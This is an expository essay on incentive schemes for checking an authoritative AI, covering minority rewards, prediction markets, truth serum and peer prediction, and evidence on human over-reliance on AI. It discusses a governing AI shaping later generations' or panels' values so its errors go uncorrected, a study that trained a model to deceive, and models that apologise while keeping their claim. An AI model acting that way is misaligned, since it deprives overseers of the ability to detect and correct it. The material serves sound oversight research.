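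Mann and Helbing compare three rewards for a correct vote: a fixed sum, an equal share of a fixed pot (a "market reward"), and a payment made only when fewer than half of the voters are right (a "minority reward"). For comparison, they calculate what happens if voters spread themselves evenly over the factors.

| Reward | What voters end up watching | Group's accuracy with 10,000 factors |
|---|---|---|
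| Fixed sum | Almost all watch the most important factor | Barely above 50% |
| Share of a pot | The most important 10% of factors | About 65% |
| None, attention spread evenly | Every factor equally | About 80% |
| Minority reward | Every factor, in proportion to its importance | Close to 100% |

Thousands of minor factors together often decide the outcome, but each one alone predicts it barely better than a coin toss. Watching a minor factor therefore rarely earns a voter much when correct voters split a shared pot. Under minority rewards, voters earn a reward only by being right when the majority is wrong. The majority goes wrong when the factors it neglects outweigh the ones it watches, so voters earn most by watching neglected factors.

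Once voters' attention to each factor matches its importance, the majority is always right, so nobody can be right against it and all rewards fall to zero. Voters keep watching the factors anyway because the model assumes that doing so takes no effort or money. If it took even a little of either, then with no reward to gain, they would stop, and Grossman and Stiglitz's paradox would return.

Minority rewards can also be exploited when people know what the majority thinks. In the worked example with the 99% authority, a citizen who checks 1,000 decisions correctly disagrees with it seven times. A contrarian who checks nothing and always votes against the authority is right ten times, so earns more. Mann and Helbing's voters can't do this because they have to vote as their factor indicates.

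A charge for mistaken dissent would keep the contrarian from profiting by dissenting indiscriminately. If a correct dissent earns *R* and a mistaken one costs *R*/99, her 990 mistakes cancel the reward for her ten successes. The citizen earns 7*R* and loses 3*R* for her 297 mistakes, which leaves her 4*R*. If each of her 1,000 checks costs $1,000, *R* must be at least $250,000 for her to break even. Hanson's scoring rule includes such a charge automatically.

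Rewarding unpopular choices can also stop an information cascade. In *Optimising collective accuracy among rational individuals in sequential decision-making with competition* (2022), a penalty for popular choices offsets what people gain by copying those who chose earlier. This works only if people's information is independent and not systematically wrong, so it would not correct a bias they all share.

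### Two ways to model a market

Another scheme pays people for pulling the group's forecast towards the truth. A 2025 paper in PNAS by Wang and several co-authors proposed it, calling the people it rewards "reformers". Wang, Su and Plotkin (2026), in *An evolutionary origin of collective decision making in humans and machines*, write the reward as

(own opinion) × (outcome − group's forecast).

Suppose a group forecasts economic growth of 2%, and each member's reward is their own forecast multiplied by the outcome minus the group's forecast. If growth is 3%, a member who said 4% earns 4 × 1 = 4, and one who said 1% earns 1. If growth is 1%, they lose 4 and 1 respectively. Members with high estimates do better when the group's forecast is too low and worse when it is too high. On a yes-or-no question, nobody earns anything when the group is right. When it is wrong, members who were right gain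 and the rest lose.

The PNAS paper compares markets to this scheme, while Mann and Helbing compare them to a shared pot. Each comparison fits some markets. At a racetrack, people who backed the winning horse divide the pool, and each receives less if many others backed it too. In Hanson's market, traders earn money only by moving the price, so they earn nothing by repeating what it already reflects, but a trader who has watched a neglected factor can profit from it, however minor. Mann and Helbing's 65% is therefore a poor guide to how a market like Hanson's would perform.

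But a reward that encourages the right behavior may still be too small to change what people do. With *b* at $1,000 and a starting price of 50%, the patron pays $693 in total if traders reveal everything there is to know, or about seven cents for each of 10,000 factors. Forecasts in these models become nearly perfect partly because observing a factor is free.

The reformers' reward also fails when factors interact, as in the example of the two inspectors. Wang and colleagues prove that no reward can make a single majority vote solve such problems if each person's opinion depends linearly on one factor. They then divide about 10,000 simulated voters into 101 groups, let each group reach a verdict, and take the majority of the verdicts. Voters earn the reward only when their opinion could change their group's verdict. This system was right 92% to 97% of the time on four problems with two factors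 each, though accuracy fell as more factors interacted.

The simulated voters copied only members of their own group, so the groups stayed different. Having very few groups or very many worked badly. The voters began with random opinions, whereas in a society that already defers, most groups would have a large majority for the authority's answer, so hardly anyone could change their group's verdict and almost nobody would earn the reward.

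### How real people respond

Rewarding people for their own accuracy can make a group less accurate. In *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity*, Bazazi, von Zimmermann and colleagues asked 141 people in 23 groups to mark places in London on a map. On some questions, participants saw the group's average answer before giving their final one. When their own correct answers earned them entries in a prize draw, they moved towards the average, and the group's answers became less diverse and less accurate. When entries depended on the group's accuracy instead, the answers stayed more diverse and the group was more accurate.

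Bazazi and colleagues did not test rewards for being right against the majority. But they point out that people can aim for such rewards only if they know what the majority thinks, and in their experiment that knowledge encouraged copying.

Forecasting contests that reward only the winner give people a reason to exaggerate their forecasts, because coming first matters rather than being close on average. *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring each forecaster against a combination of the other forecasters' predictions, weighted by how well those forecasters did on other questions. This reduces the role of luck, so a forecaster who sensibly gave an event a 6% chance is not penalized if it happens.

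The method has a serious drawback for an institution that wants dissent. If only one forecaster sees that the others are wrong, her prediction will be far from their combined prediction, so she will score badly on that question even after the outcome proves her right.

### Markets in companies and governments

Real forecasting markets have a fairly good record on questions with clear outcomes. Hanson reports that the Iowa Electronic Markets, which forecast American presidential elections, were more accurate than major opinion polls in about 76% of nearly 600 comparisons. Many of these comparisons covered the same few elections, so they amount to far fewer than 600 independent tests. Markets inside Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official sales forecasts six times out of eight, even though the official forecasters worked later and knew the market prices. If the two methods were equally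 good, the markets would do at least this well by chance about 14% of the time.

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) provides the largest body of evidence from companies, covering markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries. Company markets have problems that public ones mostly avoid, including few traders, weak incentives and participants with a stake in the result. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found some biases, but the markets still did better than other forecasting methods, according to Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015).

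Google's markets also show how traders can lose their independence. In *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008) found that prices were too optimistic, especially on days when Google's shares were rising. New employees tended to trade optimistically, and people who sat within a few feet of one another made similar trades.

The companies discontinued these markets despite their accuracy. Information Transfer Economics (2015) reports that when the study appeared, Hanson commented that for this reason, whether the markets had "worked" depends on what one means by the word. Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* also describes the record of company markets as mixed. Managers may have resisted them, because a market that gives a product a 30% chance of launching on time embarrasses whoever promised the date. The closures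 alone don't prove this, since staff could also have lost interest or the forecasts could have been of little use.

IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, funded a forecasting market on foreign events called DAGGRE, which ran from September 2011 to May 2013. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, 2016) reports about 300 users a month and 100 open questions at a time. DAGGRE paid users $3,000 a month regardless of performance, or about $10 each if that was the total. Its successor, SciCast, which covered science and technology, was to have about 3,000 unpaid users and 1,000 questions. Both markets come to about three users per question, which is too few if traders have to find one another, so an automated trader is a natural fit.

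These markets competed with polls, sales forecasts and other methods that often miss, not with an authority that is right 99% of the time.

### AI forecasters

AI systems could trade in markets that have too few traders. *ForesightFlow* (2026), a study of how private information leaks into market prices, cites a 2024 result in which combined forecasts from several language models were nearly as accurate as those of a human crowd. Models have improved greatly since then, so AI forecasters are probably more accurate in 2026.

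The main benefit would be cheaper checking. If an AI system can do the $1,000 check for $10, the patron can cut *b* from about $41,000 to about $410. Many small errors that no person would look for at the old subsidy would become worth finding.

But the forecasters must differ from the authority. If the authority is an AI system and most traders run copies of it, they will share its blind spots and leave the price at 99%. The patron could look for traders with different training or data. Subsidising them would lose the patron little, because the scoring rule pays for corrections and charges for mistakes.

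A price also doesn't show why traders disagree. If it falls from 99% to 90%, the authority learns that someone disagrees but not which document it misread. *Evidence Markets* proposes a version of Hanson's rule in which traders submit evidence along with their estimates. This could bring a bet closer to demonstrating the authority's error, since others can check the evidence before the outcome is known.

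### Slow outcomes and interested traders

A trader's deposit stays locked up until the market settles. Suppose the price implies a 1% chance that the authority is wrong, and she knows it is 2%. A contract that pays $1 if the authority is wrong costs her one cent and is worth two, so she can expect at most to double her money. At 4% interest, a safe investment doubles in about 18 years. If the market will take longer than that to settle, she will not bet unless it pays interest on deposits.

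Even if their stakes earn interest, few people will research a question when a bet on it may not pay out until they are old. A market could let them bet on next year's price instead, but they would then profit by predicting other traders' opinions, which might be as mistaken as the authority's.

People with a stake in the decision may also try to move the price. Suppose traders have brought it down to the correct 90% and an official wants the decision to look safer. With *b* at $1,000, pushing the price back to 99% costs the official $144 on average. That money goes to the next informed trader who corrects the price, which gives critics a reason to return. But $144 is trivial to someone defending a large project, and even with *b* at $41,000 the cost is only about $5,900 each time. A manipulator with enough money could outlast a small group of critics. In public election markets in 2024,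 very large traders caused some distortions, though according to Asterisk the markets performed well in the end.

Insiders are a harder problem. Their trades can usefully reveal what an institution is hiding, but an official who can cause an error can also bet on it beforehand. With the larger subsidy, she could make up to $188,000, and she wouldn't need an accomplice as she would for a dishonest bounty claim.

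### Betting on decisions

A *decision market* helps someone choose by forecasting what would follow from each option, whereas most of these markets forecast whether something will happen. Hanson's examples include a company's share price if it fires its chief executive and a patient's lifespan if she gets a particular treatment. Traders bet on the result of each option, and the market cancels bets on options that nobody takes. The logarithmic rule suits these markets because betting on what follows from a decision doesn't change the estimated chance of the decision itself.

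With a trusted authority, most of the useful bets would be cancelled. If decision-makers follow its advice 99% of the time, a bet on the alternative counts in only one case in a hundred, which cuts an average profit of $144 to $1.44. The forecasts can also be misleading. A board may dismiss its chief executive only when it has learned of serious trouble, so a low forecast share price after a dismissal may reflect that trouble rather than the effect of the dismissal.

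Choosing at random in a small share of cases would help with both problems. But when the authority is nearly always right, this would usually mean deliberately taking the worse option, which few institutions could justify for an important decision.

Somebody must also decide what the market will measure. Traders can forecast which treatment will lengthen a patient's life, but their bets cannot establish whether she should prefer a longer life to a more comfortable one. If a governing AI pursued the wrong measure of success, traders who forecast that measure perfectly would make money without correcting the AI's mistake about values. Hanson assumes that people will someday be able to verify the outcome with little controversy. Mann and Helbing limit minority rewards in the same way, excluding questions that have no true answer, such as matters of taste, and questions whose true answer nobody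 can ever discover.

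## Settling a claim of error when no outcome settles it

Bounties, audits and forecasting markets all need an adjudicator. On questions of fact, a later event can often settle the claim, as when a bridge stands or falls. But suppose a governing AI makes a society richer and less free. We can measure how much wealth the society gained, but no later event will prove that people should have had more freedom and less money. A critic who says so is alleging a value error, and nobody can pay her for the criticism, or charge her for a false alarm, until someone rules on the claim.

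### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

One substitute for an outcome is other people's answers. In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), Drazen Prelec asks each person for her own answer and for a prediction of how many people will give each answer. Everyone who gives answer *k* then receives

ln(*x*ₖ/*y*ₖ),

where *x*ₖ is the share of people who gave that answer and *y*ₖ is the average prediction of that share (a geometric mean). Suppose 30% of people call a policy wrong and everyone had predicted 15%. Those who called it wrong score ln(30/15), or about 0.69, and the rest score ln(70/85), or about −0.19.

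A second payment rewards accurate predictions. Someone who predicted 30% loses nothing, and someone who predicted 15% loses 0.07 times a weight the organiser chooses. If the weight is 1, all the scores add up to zero, so the organiser only moves money between participants.

Honesty pays because people's own opinions are evidence about other people's. Suppose it is equally likely at the outset that 30% or 10% of citizens privately think the policy wrong. A citizen who thinks it wrong will now put the chance of the higher figure at three in four and predict 25%. One who thinks it right will predict about 19%. Each therefore expects her own view to be more common than the average prediction implies. If everyone else is honest, they can expect these scores for their answers:

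| Private view | If she says "wrong" | If she says "right" |
|---|---|---|
| The policy is wrong | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| The policy is right | −0.20 | 0.01 |

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports tests in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. One-third of the items were invented. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise these, and paying participants by their scores made them more truthful. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the same score to train language models to stop telling users what they want to hear.

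The method could help where people check an authority privately and then keep quiet. In the example where the authority is right 99% of the time and citizens are right 70% of the time, most dissents are mistaken, so citizens would predict about 31% dissent on any question. When the authority is wrong, about 70% dissent, and each dissenter scores about 0.8. The unexpectedly high dissent would also show the institution which question to look at again.

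But the score gives people only a weak reason to check. Even if everyone else checks and answers honestly, a citizen who checks averages 0.006 points more than one who endorses the authority without checking. If checking costs her $1,000, it is worthwhile only if each point is worth at least about $165,000.

The score also rewards honest answers even when they are mistaken. If propaganda had persuaded 30% of citizens that a just policy was wrong, those citizens would also score 0.69.

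### Peer prediction

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced a related method in 2005, *peer prediction*, which pays people for reports that help to predict other people's reports (*Buying Private Data without Verification*, 2014). In the policy example, if one citizen says "wrong", the estimated chance that another will say it rises from 20% to 25%. The first citizen earns ln(25/20), or 0.22, if the second also says "wrong", and loses 0.06 otherwise. The organiser of the original method had to know the probabilities beforehand to calculate these payments.

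A language model can now estimate the probabilities that peer prediction requires. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This restored most of its lost accuracy, although the model that supplied the probabilities was about a sixtieth of its size. Retraining on the direct verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter model worked less well. In separate tests, models acting as judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than 100-fold.

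This is encouraging for anyone who must oversee a system more capable than themselves. But Qiu and colleagues used questions with known answers, and they hid those answers during training and used them only to measure accuracy. Honest answers to such questions are similar because the truth influences them all, whereas on questions of value they may also be similar because people grew up with the same prejudice.

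Moral views also have more gradations than "right" and "wrong". *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) models people who must report a finely graded impression as one of two answers, and so must choose a cut-off. Only some cut-offs are stable when people's pay depends on what others report. People may therefore change how bad a policy must be before they call it wrong, without changing their opinion of it.

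### When everyone consults the authority

When a scheme pays people for matching one another, everyone can match by reporting the same fixed answer, and telling the truth typically isn't the best-paid strategy. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) describes this well-known weakness and presents a modification that in general makes truth-telling the best-paid strategy, at least when each person has a single yes-or-no signal.

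People usually have more than one signal they could report. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) uses the example of students who grade one another's essays. A student can read an essay carefully or just glance at its length. The organiser sees only the grades, and any pattern of agreement that careful reading could produce might also come from glancing. If the organiser doesn't know the signals' statistics in advance, no payment rule based on the grades alone can guarantee that careful reading earns the most. Since glancing takes no effort, there are always situations in which every student would be better off if all of them glanced. In some experiments participants reported truthfully, but in another they settled on uninformative answers.

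An authority's published answer is a signal of this kind that everyone can see. Suppose 999 of 1,000 citizens repeat it and one correctly reports that it is wrong. If the scheme pays people for matching a randomly chosen peer, she earns nothing. Under Prelec's scoring, her score could even be negative. If people had predicted 1% dissent and only 0.1% dissented, she would score ln(0.1/1), or −2.3.

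Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, offer a partial solution to the problem of paid survey workers copying their answers from an AI. The organiser asks an AI the same questions, then compares workers only within a set of questions to which the AI gave the same answer. A worker gains a point when she agrees with a peer on one question, and loses a point when her answer to that question matches the peer's answer to a different one. A worker who merely copies the AI therefore gains points about as often as she loses them.

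The test mixed simulated cheats, some of whom copied GPT-4, into real data on which of two AI answers people preferred. The adjusted score ranked a real worker above a cheat about 85% of the time, compared with 70% for the unadjusted score. It worked best when the organiser used the same model as the cheats, which would be easy if a society had a single governing AI. The score does not protect against people who form their own view and then blend it with the AI's.

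Zhang and colleagues assume that human judgment is the standard. Their method therefore rewards whatever people agree on beyond what the AI says, whether that is a moral insight or a prejudice that the AI lacks. It still doesn't reward an insight that only one person has. Many moral reforms began with very few supporters, so scores based on agreement would have discouraged the first reformers. Anyone who can coordinate or persuade a large group can also control what such a scheme rewards.

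### Markets that settle themselves

In an ordinary forecasting market, the outcome determines what each trader earns. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use the last trader's forecast instead. The market closes with a small fixed probability after each forecast. If a trader moved the estimate from *p* to *q* and the last forecast is *r*, she receives

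*b* [*r* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))],

which is the logarithmic scoring rule with *r* in place of the outcome. With *b* at $1,000, someone who moved the estimate from 50% to 70% earns $167 if the last trader says 80%, and loses $87 if the last trader says 50%.

A trader might try to mislead whoever settles her pay. Suppose she believes the probability is 49% but announces 99%. If the next trader knows little and trusts her, he will also say about 99%, and she will score much better than if she had been honest. To prevent this, the organiser pays the last few traders a flat fee, so that several people with their own information always come between a scored trader and the final forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, with enough flat-fee traders, honesty is each trader's best choice if the others are honest too. If everyone repeats the same forecast, the scored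 traders earn nothing.

The proof requires that each trader's information be independent of the others', given the truth. This condition fails if the traders have all consulted one authority. The paper leaves experiments to future work.

In *Collective Intelligence in Science*, Osipov and Osipov (2026) argue that traders need to exchange evidence as well as prices. Suppose a hypothesis and two rivals are equally likely. One expert has ruled out the first rival and another has ruled out the second, so each gives the hypothesis a 50% chance. If they see only each other's probabilities, they may assume they have the same evidence and stay at 50%. If they share their evidence, both reach 100%.

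In their market, each participant starts with the same amount of play money and can post in a public chat. Trading closes after a quiet spell, and the organiser then draws the result at random, with a probability equal to the final price, so a hypothesis priced at 70% has a 70% chance of winning. Organisers can later give real rewards in proportion to the play money people hold. Someone with new evidence does best to buy before publishing it, because the evidence will move the price.

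Osipov and Osipov cite an earlier experiment with a simulated puzzle about genes. Market prices failed to combine participants' private information in half of the cases, but were right in every case when the information was public. This result supports their use of a chat, but their complete design is untested.

A lone critic of an authority's values would earn nothing in this market either. Suppose the price gives the authority a 99% chance of being right, and she pays one cent for a contract worth $1 if the draw goes against it. If she persuades nobody, the price stays at 99%, her contract pays off one time in a hundred, and she breaks even on average, however right she is. She can profit if she has a document showing that the authority ignored some group's interests, because the theory assumes that traders can verify what others publish. But no document can prove that those interests should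 have counted for more, so on a pure question of value the market rewards traders for being persuasive.

Osipov and Osipov suggest that the organiser might begin by publicly asking a language model for arguments on both sides. If that model is the authority under review, everyone starts from its answer. A coordinated group with most of the play money could also set the final price, and therefore the odds of the draw.

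### A panel for one question in twenty

An institution could instead pay for trustworthy answers to only a few questions, chosen so that nobody knows in advance which ones. After all claims are submitted, a public lottery picks 5% of the disputed questions, and an independent panel studies each at length. The institution settles only the claims about those questions and multiplies every reward and penalty by 20. Expected pay is unchanged, because 5% of 20 is 1. If a panel costs $100,000 per question, studying 50 of 1,000 disputed questions costs $5 million, compared with $100 million for all of them.

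The larger stakes increase the risk for critics. A $200,000 bounty becomes a 5% chance of $4 million, so a checker who has found ten real errors has a 60% chance of getting nothing. A $200 deposit against groundless claims becomes $4,000, which would deter critics with little money. As with opposed advocates, the added risk favours organisations that can spread it.

Gao and colleagues analysed a similar scheme, in which the organiser compares a person's report with a trusted one with probability *p* and otherwise pays a flat sum. If careful work costs *c* and raises the expected reward in a comparison by *G*, it is worthwhile when

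*pG* ≥ *c*.

If a check costs $1,000 and the chance of comparison is 5%, *G* must be at least $20,000. Careful work is then the best choice even if everyone else is lazy, because nobody's pay depends on what her peers do. Gao and colleagues proved that, under fairly natural conditions, this scheme needs no more trusted reports than adding spot checks to any of the peer-prediction schemes they examined. They also report that such a system worked well over three years in a large class, where teaching assistants could supply the trusted grades.

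This calculation can fail when the authority is very good, because *G* can be negative. A citizen would match a perfectly accurate panel 70% of the time by reporting her own findings, but 99% of the time by copying the authority. Rewarding agreement with the panel would therefore encourage deference to the authority. The institution should instead reward objections that the panel upholds and penalize those it rejects.

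The panel design assumes that careful deliberation gets closer to the right values than the authority does, or at least makes different mistakes. Unlike a score based on agreement, a panel can ask for the reasons behind a change in values. But its members will judge those reasons by their own values. If the authority has gradually corrupted the whole society's values, theirs have probably changed too, and critics will learn to predict the panel's verdicts instead of looking for errors.

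Whoever chooses the members, writes their briefings or runs the lottery could capture the panel. Choosing members at random would help with the first risk. If members ask the authority to help them understand a difficult question, the authority may in effect judge its own work. The classroom trial is evidence that occasional checks can motivate people when graders know what good work looks like, but the panel is an untested proposal for disputes about a society's aims.

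### Waiting for later generations

People often expect the future to vindicate them. An institution could record today's objections, let people 50 years from now decide which were right, and pay the critics who made those. A fund that set aside $200,000 for an objection and earned 4% a year could pay about $1.4 million after 50 years. The critic might sell her claim to an investor in the meantime, but the investor would probably pay little for it, because its value would depend on moral opinion decades later.

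The error continues while people wait for a verdict. If the verdict takes 50 years, a decision that costs each of a million people one dollar a year will have cost them $50 million. If the decision is irreversible, the verdict can only help people avoid similar decisions.

Delayed judgment assumes that moral understanding improves with time, or at least that later people can see their ancestors' mistakes more clearly. The verdict may also depend on the date of judgment. A bet on Justice O'Connor's "undue burden" test would have won if settled in 2000 and lost if settled in 2025, after the Supreme Court abandoned the test.

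Later generations will approve of their own values whether those values are an improvement or a corruption. An authority that educates and advises them for 50 years could therefore bias their verdict on it without changing the procedure. Suppose uninfluenced judges would condemn 80% of the authority's value errors and 20% of its sound decisions, but there is a 30% chance that its influence has made them approve of everything. The chance of condemnation is then 56% for an error and 14% for a sound decision, so condemnation is still four times as likely for an error. But the chance of approval is 86% for a sound decision and 44% for an error, so approval is only about twice as likely for a sound decision, compared with four times as likely without the influence.

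When an authority has shaped later generations, their criticism of it deserves more weight than their praise, but only if its influence always pushes people towards approval. An authority could also teach people to condemn its past decisions for being too cautious.

### Standards fixed in advance

A society could write down its commitments before it hands important decisions to an authority, and reward critics who show that the authority has broken one. An adjudicator could then settle part of a dispute about values by checking the authority's conduct against a text. This is fairly easy for a specific commitment, such as a promise that nobody will go to prison without a public hearing, but a promise to promote human flourishing would still require the adjudicator to resolve the dispute about values.

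Relying on recorded commitments assumes that the values people held at the start are worth protecting, or at least that departing from them is riskier than keeping them. The record can show that values have changed, but not whether the change is for the better. If a society had recorded in 1850 that only men may vote, a critic could later have collected a reward for reporting women's suffrage as an error. Allowing amendments would avoid this, but an authority that persuades people of its views could also persuade them to amend the text. It could also leave the text unchanged and gain control over whoever interprets it. It might be safer for a breach to trigger a delay and a public review than to reverse the decision automatically.

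A community that doesn't consult the authority would provide a living standard for checking it. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a small-scale version, in which two groups trade on the same question in separate markets without seeing each other's prices, and the organiser scores each group against the other's forecasts. Srinivasan and colleagues prefer a single market, however, because each separate price contains only half of the information.

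Isolated communities could give some evidence about why a society's values changed. Suppose the society that follows the authority has adopted a new moral view, while four isolated communities have kept the old one. If a good argument caused the change, and each community had an even chance of discovering it for itself, the chance that none of the four would have found it is about 6%. If the authority's influence caused the change, and each community had a 90% chance of keeping the old view, the chance that all four would have kept it is about 66%. The result is therefore about ten times as likely if the change came from the authority's influence as if it came from a good argument.

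But the new view might depend on facts that only the authority had found, such as which animals feel pain. The organisers would have to pass on these facts without the authority's conclusions, and whoever decides what counts as a fact could influence the result. The comparison also assumes that the isolated communities don't share a prejudice that keeps all of them from recognising a good argument.

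Isolation would harm the people living in it, because they would make many mistakes that the authority could have prevented. A community might accept the authority's advice on medicine and engineering and refuse it on questions of value, but much practical advice has values built into it. Adults could agree to live in isolation for a few years, but children born there could not. A local leader could also take control of an isolated community more easily than a large, open society.

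Shorter separations would reduce these drawbacks. Members of a panel could live without the authority's advice for a year before judging its decisions, though a year may not undo habits of thought they have had since childhood. Separated communities and such panels are untested as checks on an authority's values. They would have to start early, because a society that has relied on one authority for a generation may have nobody left whose values developed without it.

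## What reliance on AI does to the people who would check it

Every design so far, from bounties to isolated communities, needs people who can judge an authority's decisions without its help. When the authority is an AI system, people who rely on it may stop checking its answers, lose the ability to check them, or come to share its values and so no longer recognize its value errors. Researchers have measured the first effect in experiments. The evidence on the second is mixed, and the third is still an inference from models, usage data and studies of persuasion.

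The losses also call for different remedies. Payment can persuade a capable person to start checking again, and practice may restore a lost skill. But someone who has adopted the AI's values could carefully check its decisions and still sincerely approve of its mistakes.

### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) compares two views of how a person should treat the verdict of an AI that is more reliable than she is. On *preemptionism*, which the philosopher Linda Zagzebski has defended for human authorities, the verdict should replace the person's own reasons. On a *total evidence* view, she should weigh the verdict with her own reasons, though it may count for much more than they do.

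The main argument for preemptionism is that the authority has the better track record, so any compromise with it seems to lower accuracy. If the citizen who is right 70% of the time followed her own judgment in a random tenth of her disagreements with the authority that is right 99% of the time, she would lose about 30 right answers in 1,000 and gain fewer than one. Her accuracy would fall from 99% to about 96%.

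Someone who weighed the evidence correctly would not make that compromise. She would still act on the authority's answer, because her disagreement barely lowers the chance that the answer is right. A preemptionist would do the same but discard her own finding. The person who weighs the evidence keeps hers, so an institution could combine her dissent with other people's.

Lange argues that familiar objections to preemptionism, the view that an authority's judgment should replace one's own reasons, are stronger when the authority is an AI. The AI may have overlooked something the user knows, but its record encourages her to assume that it has not. People in a corrupt community may trust the wrong authority, and an AI shows fewer warning signs, such as hesitation, than a person does. If the AI's reasoning is also opaque, the user gives up her own reasons without getting any in return.

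Lange proposes that a user defer to an AI by default, but withhold or revisit her deference in four cases: if the question lies outside the domain where the AI has proved reliable, if there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if she has a reason that the AI plausibly did not consider. The first case would cover many of a governing AI's decisions, because they would depend on value judgments, while its record would mainly be on questions of fact.

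Lange expects this rule to preserve experts' skills because they must watch for exceptions. But exceptions would be rare with a very good authority, and people tend to miss things they rarely see.

In the talk *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from human weakness. People mistake hard cases for easy ones, so they follow an AI's advice least when it would help them most. Decision-makers who know this about themselves should commit in advance to defer, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast. If they don't, Himmelreich argues, other people may bind them.

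*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial that gives this argument some support. Fifty doctors worked through written cases, some with access to the language model GPT-4 and some without. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, while the model alone scored 92%. Doctors who had bound themselves to accept the model's diagnoses would probably have done much better on those cases. The trial did not measure why access helped so little.

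Binding people to defer to the AI makes individual decisions more accurate but removes the check on them. One remedy listed in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) is for people to record their own view before they see the AI's. An institution could then preserve accuracy by acting on the AI's answer, and keep the recorded views as an independent check. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent human and AI judgments improves accuracy. However, the institution might have to pay people to think hard about views that will not affect its decision.

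### Following wrong advice

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines *over-reliance* as accepting wrong advice and *under-reliance* as rejecting right advice. In one experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, and the most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. These figures show that experts are susceptible to over-reliance, but they don't measure how often experts go wrong in practice, where AI systems make far fewer errors and readings have consequences.

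An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. In another trial, 44 doctors had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Those who received deliberately wrong suggestions still reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced the harm. In a further experiment, the same wrong advice misled doctors about equally whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert, so part of the problem is relying on advice from any source.

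People reject some wrong advice from AI, but they also reject a lot of right advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested several ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. With one presentation, people overrode 44% of the wrong advice and 32% of the right advice; with another, 35% and 23%. Richer presentations changed how often people followed the AI but did not make them better at telling when it was wrong. On a set of low-confidence questions in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

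Such overrides are weaker evidence than the citizen's dissents, because even in the first version people were less than 1.4 times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice. At that rate, it takes 15 net dissents, not six, before an authority that is right 99% of the time is more likely wrong than right. Even that figure assumes the dissents are independent, which is doubtful when everyone has seen the same advice.

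Rewarding accuracy can bring back some of the checking. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes five experiments in which the AI's advice was usually wrong. Mere access to it almost eliminated "I don't know" answers. Without a reward for accuracy, people with the AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so they must have abandoned some correct answers. When accuracy was rewarded, people consulted the AI less, said "I don't know" somewhat more often and gave more correct answers. This is encouraging for designs that reward checking, at least while people still have the skill to do it.

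### What happens when users object

A user who doubts an answer can also challenge the AI directly. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) tested each of 14 language models with 2,310 scripted challenges, such as "That's completely false", and classified the 32,340 replies. The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it in fewer than 2%.

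The tone of a reply was a poor guide to whether the model had changed its claim. The model validated the user in 85% of replies, for instance with praise or an apology, but it kept its original claim in 59% of the replies that contained an apology. A user may therefore believe that her objection worked when the model has not changed its claim.

Keeping the claim was often the right response, since about 96% of the models' initial answers to factual questions were correct and the scripted challenges contained no new evidence. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. If a model drops a claim just because a user contradicts it, the change is not evidence that the user was right.

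In one study, when users challenged a model's health advice, 57% of replies referred them to a professional or another outside source. The rate was only about 14% in politics and 15% in religion, which have no single recognised profession to consult and where a second opinion about values could be especially useful. The study covered one challenge per conversation, so it does not show what happens when a user keeps arguing.

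### Losing the ability to check

Laws such as the European Union's AI Act require human oversight of high-risk systems. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), people maintain the skills needed for oversight through practice, but AI systems now do the work that gave them practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* puts the concern more strongly: "Oversight degrades the overseer".

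The best-known direct evidence comes from Budzyń and colleagues' 2025 study of four Polish colonoscopy centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths on the screen. It covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the system in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before to 22.4% after.

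The study did not randomise doctors or patients, so a change in the kind of patient or some other trend could explain part of the fall. HMP Global Learning Network quotes the researchers as concluding that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection in unassisted colonoscopy.

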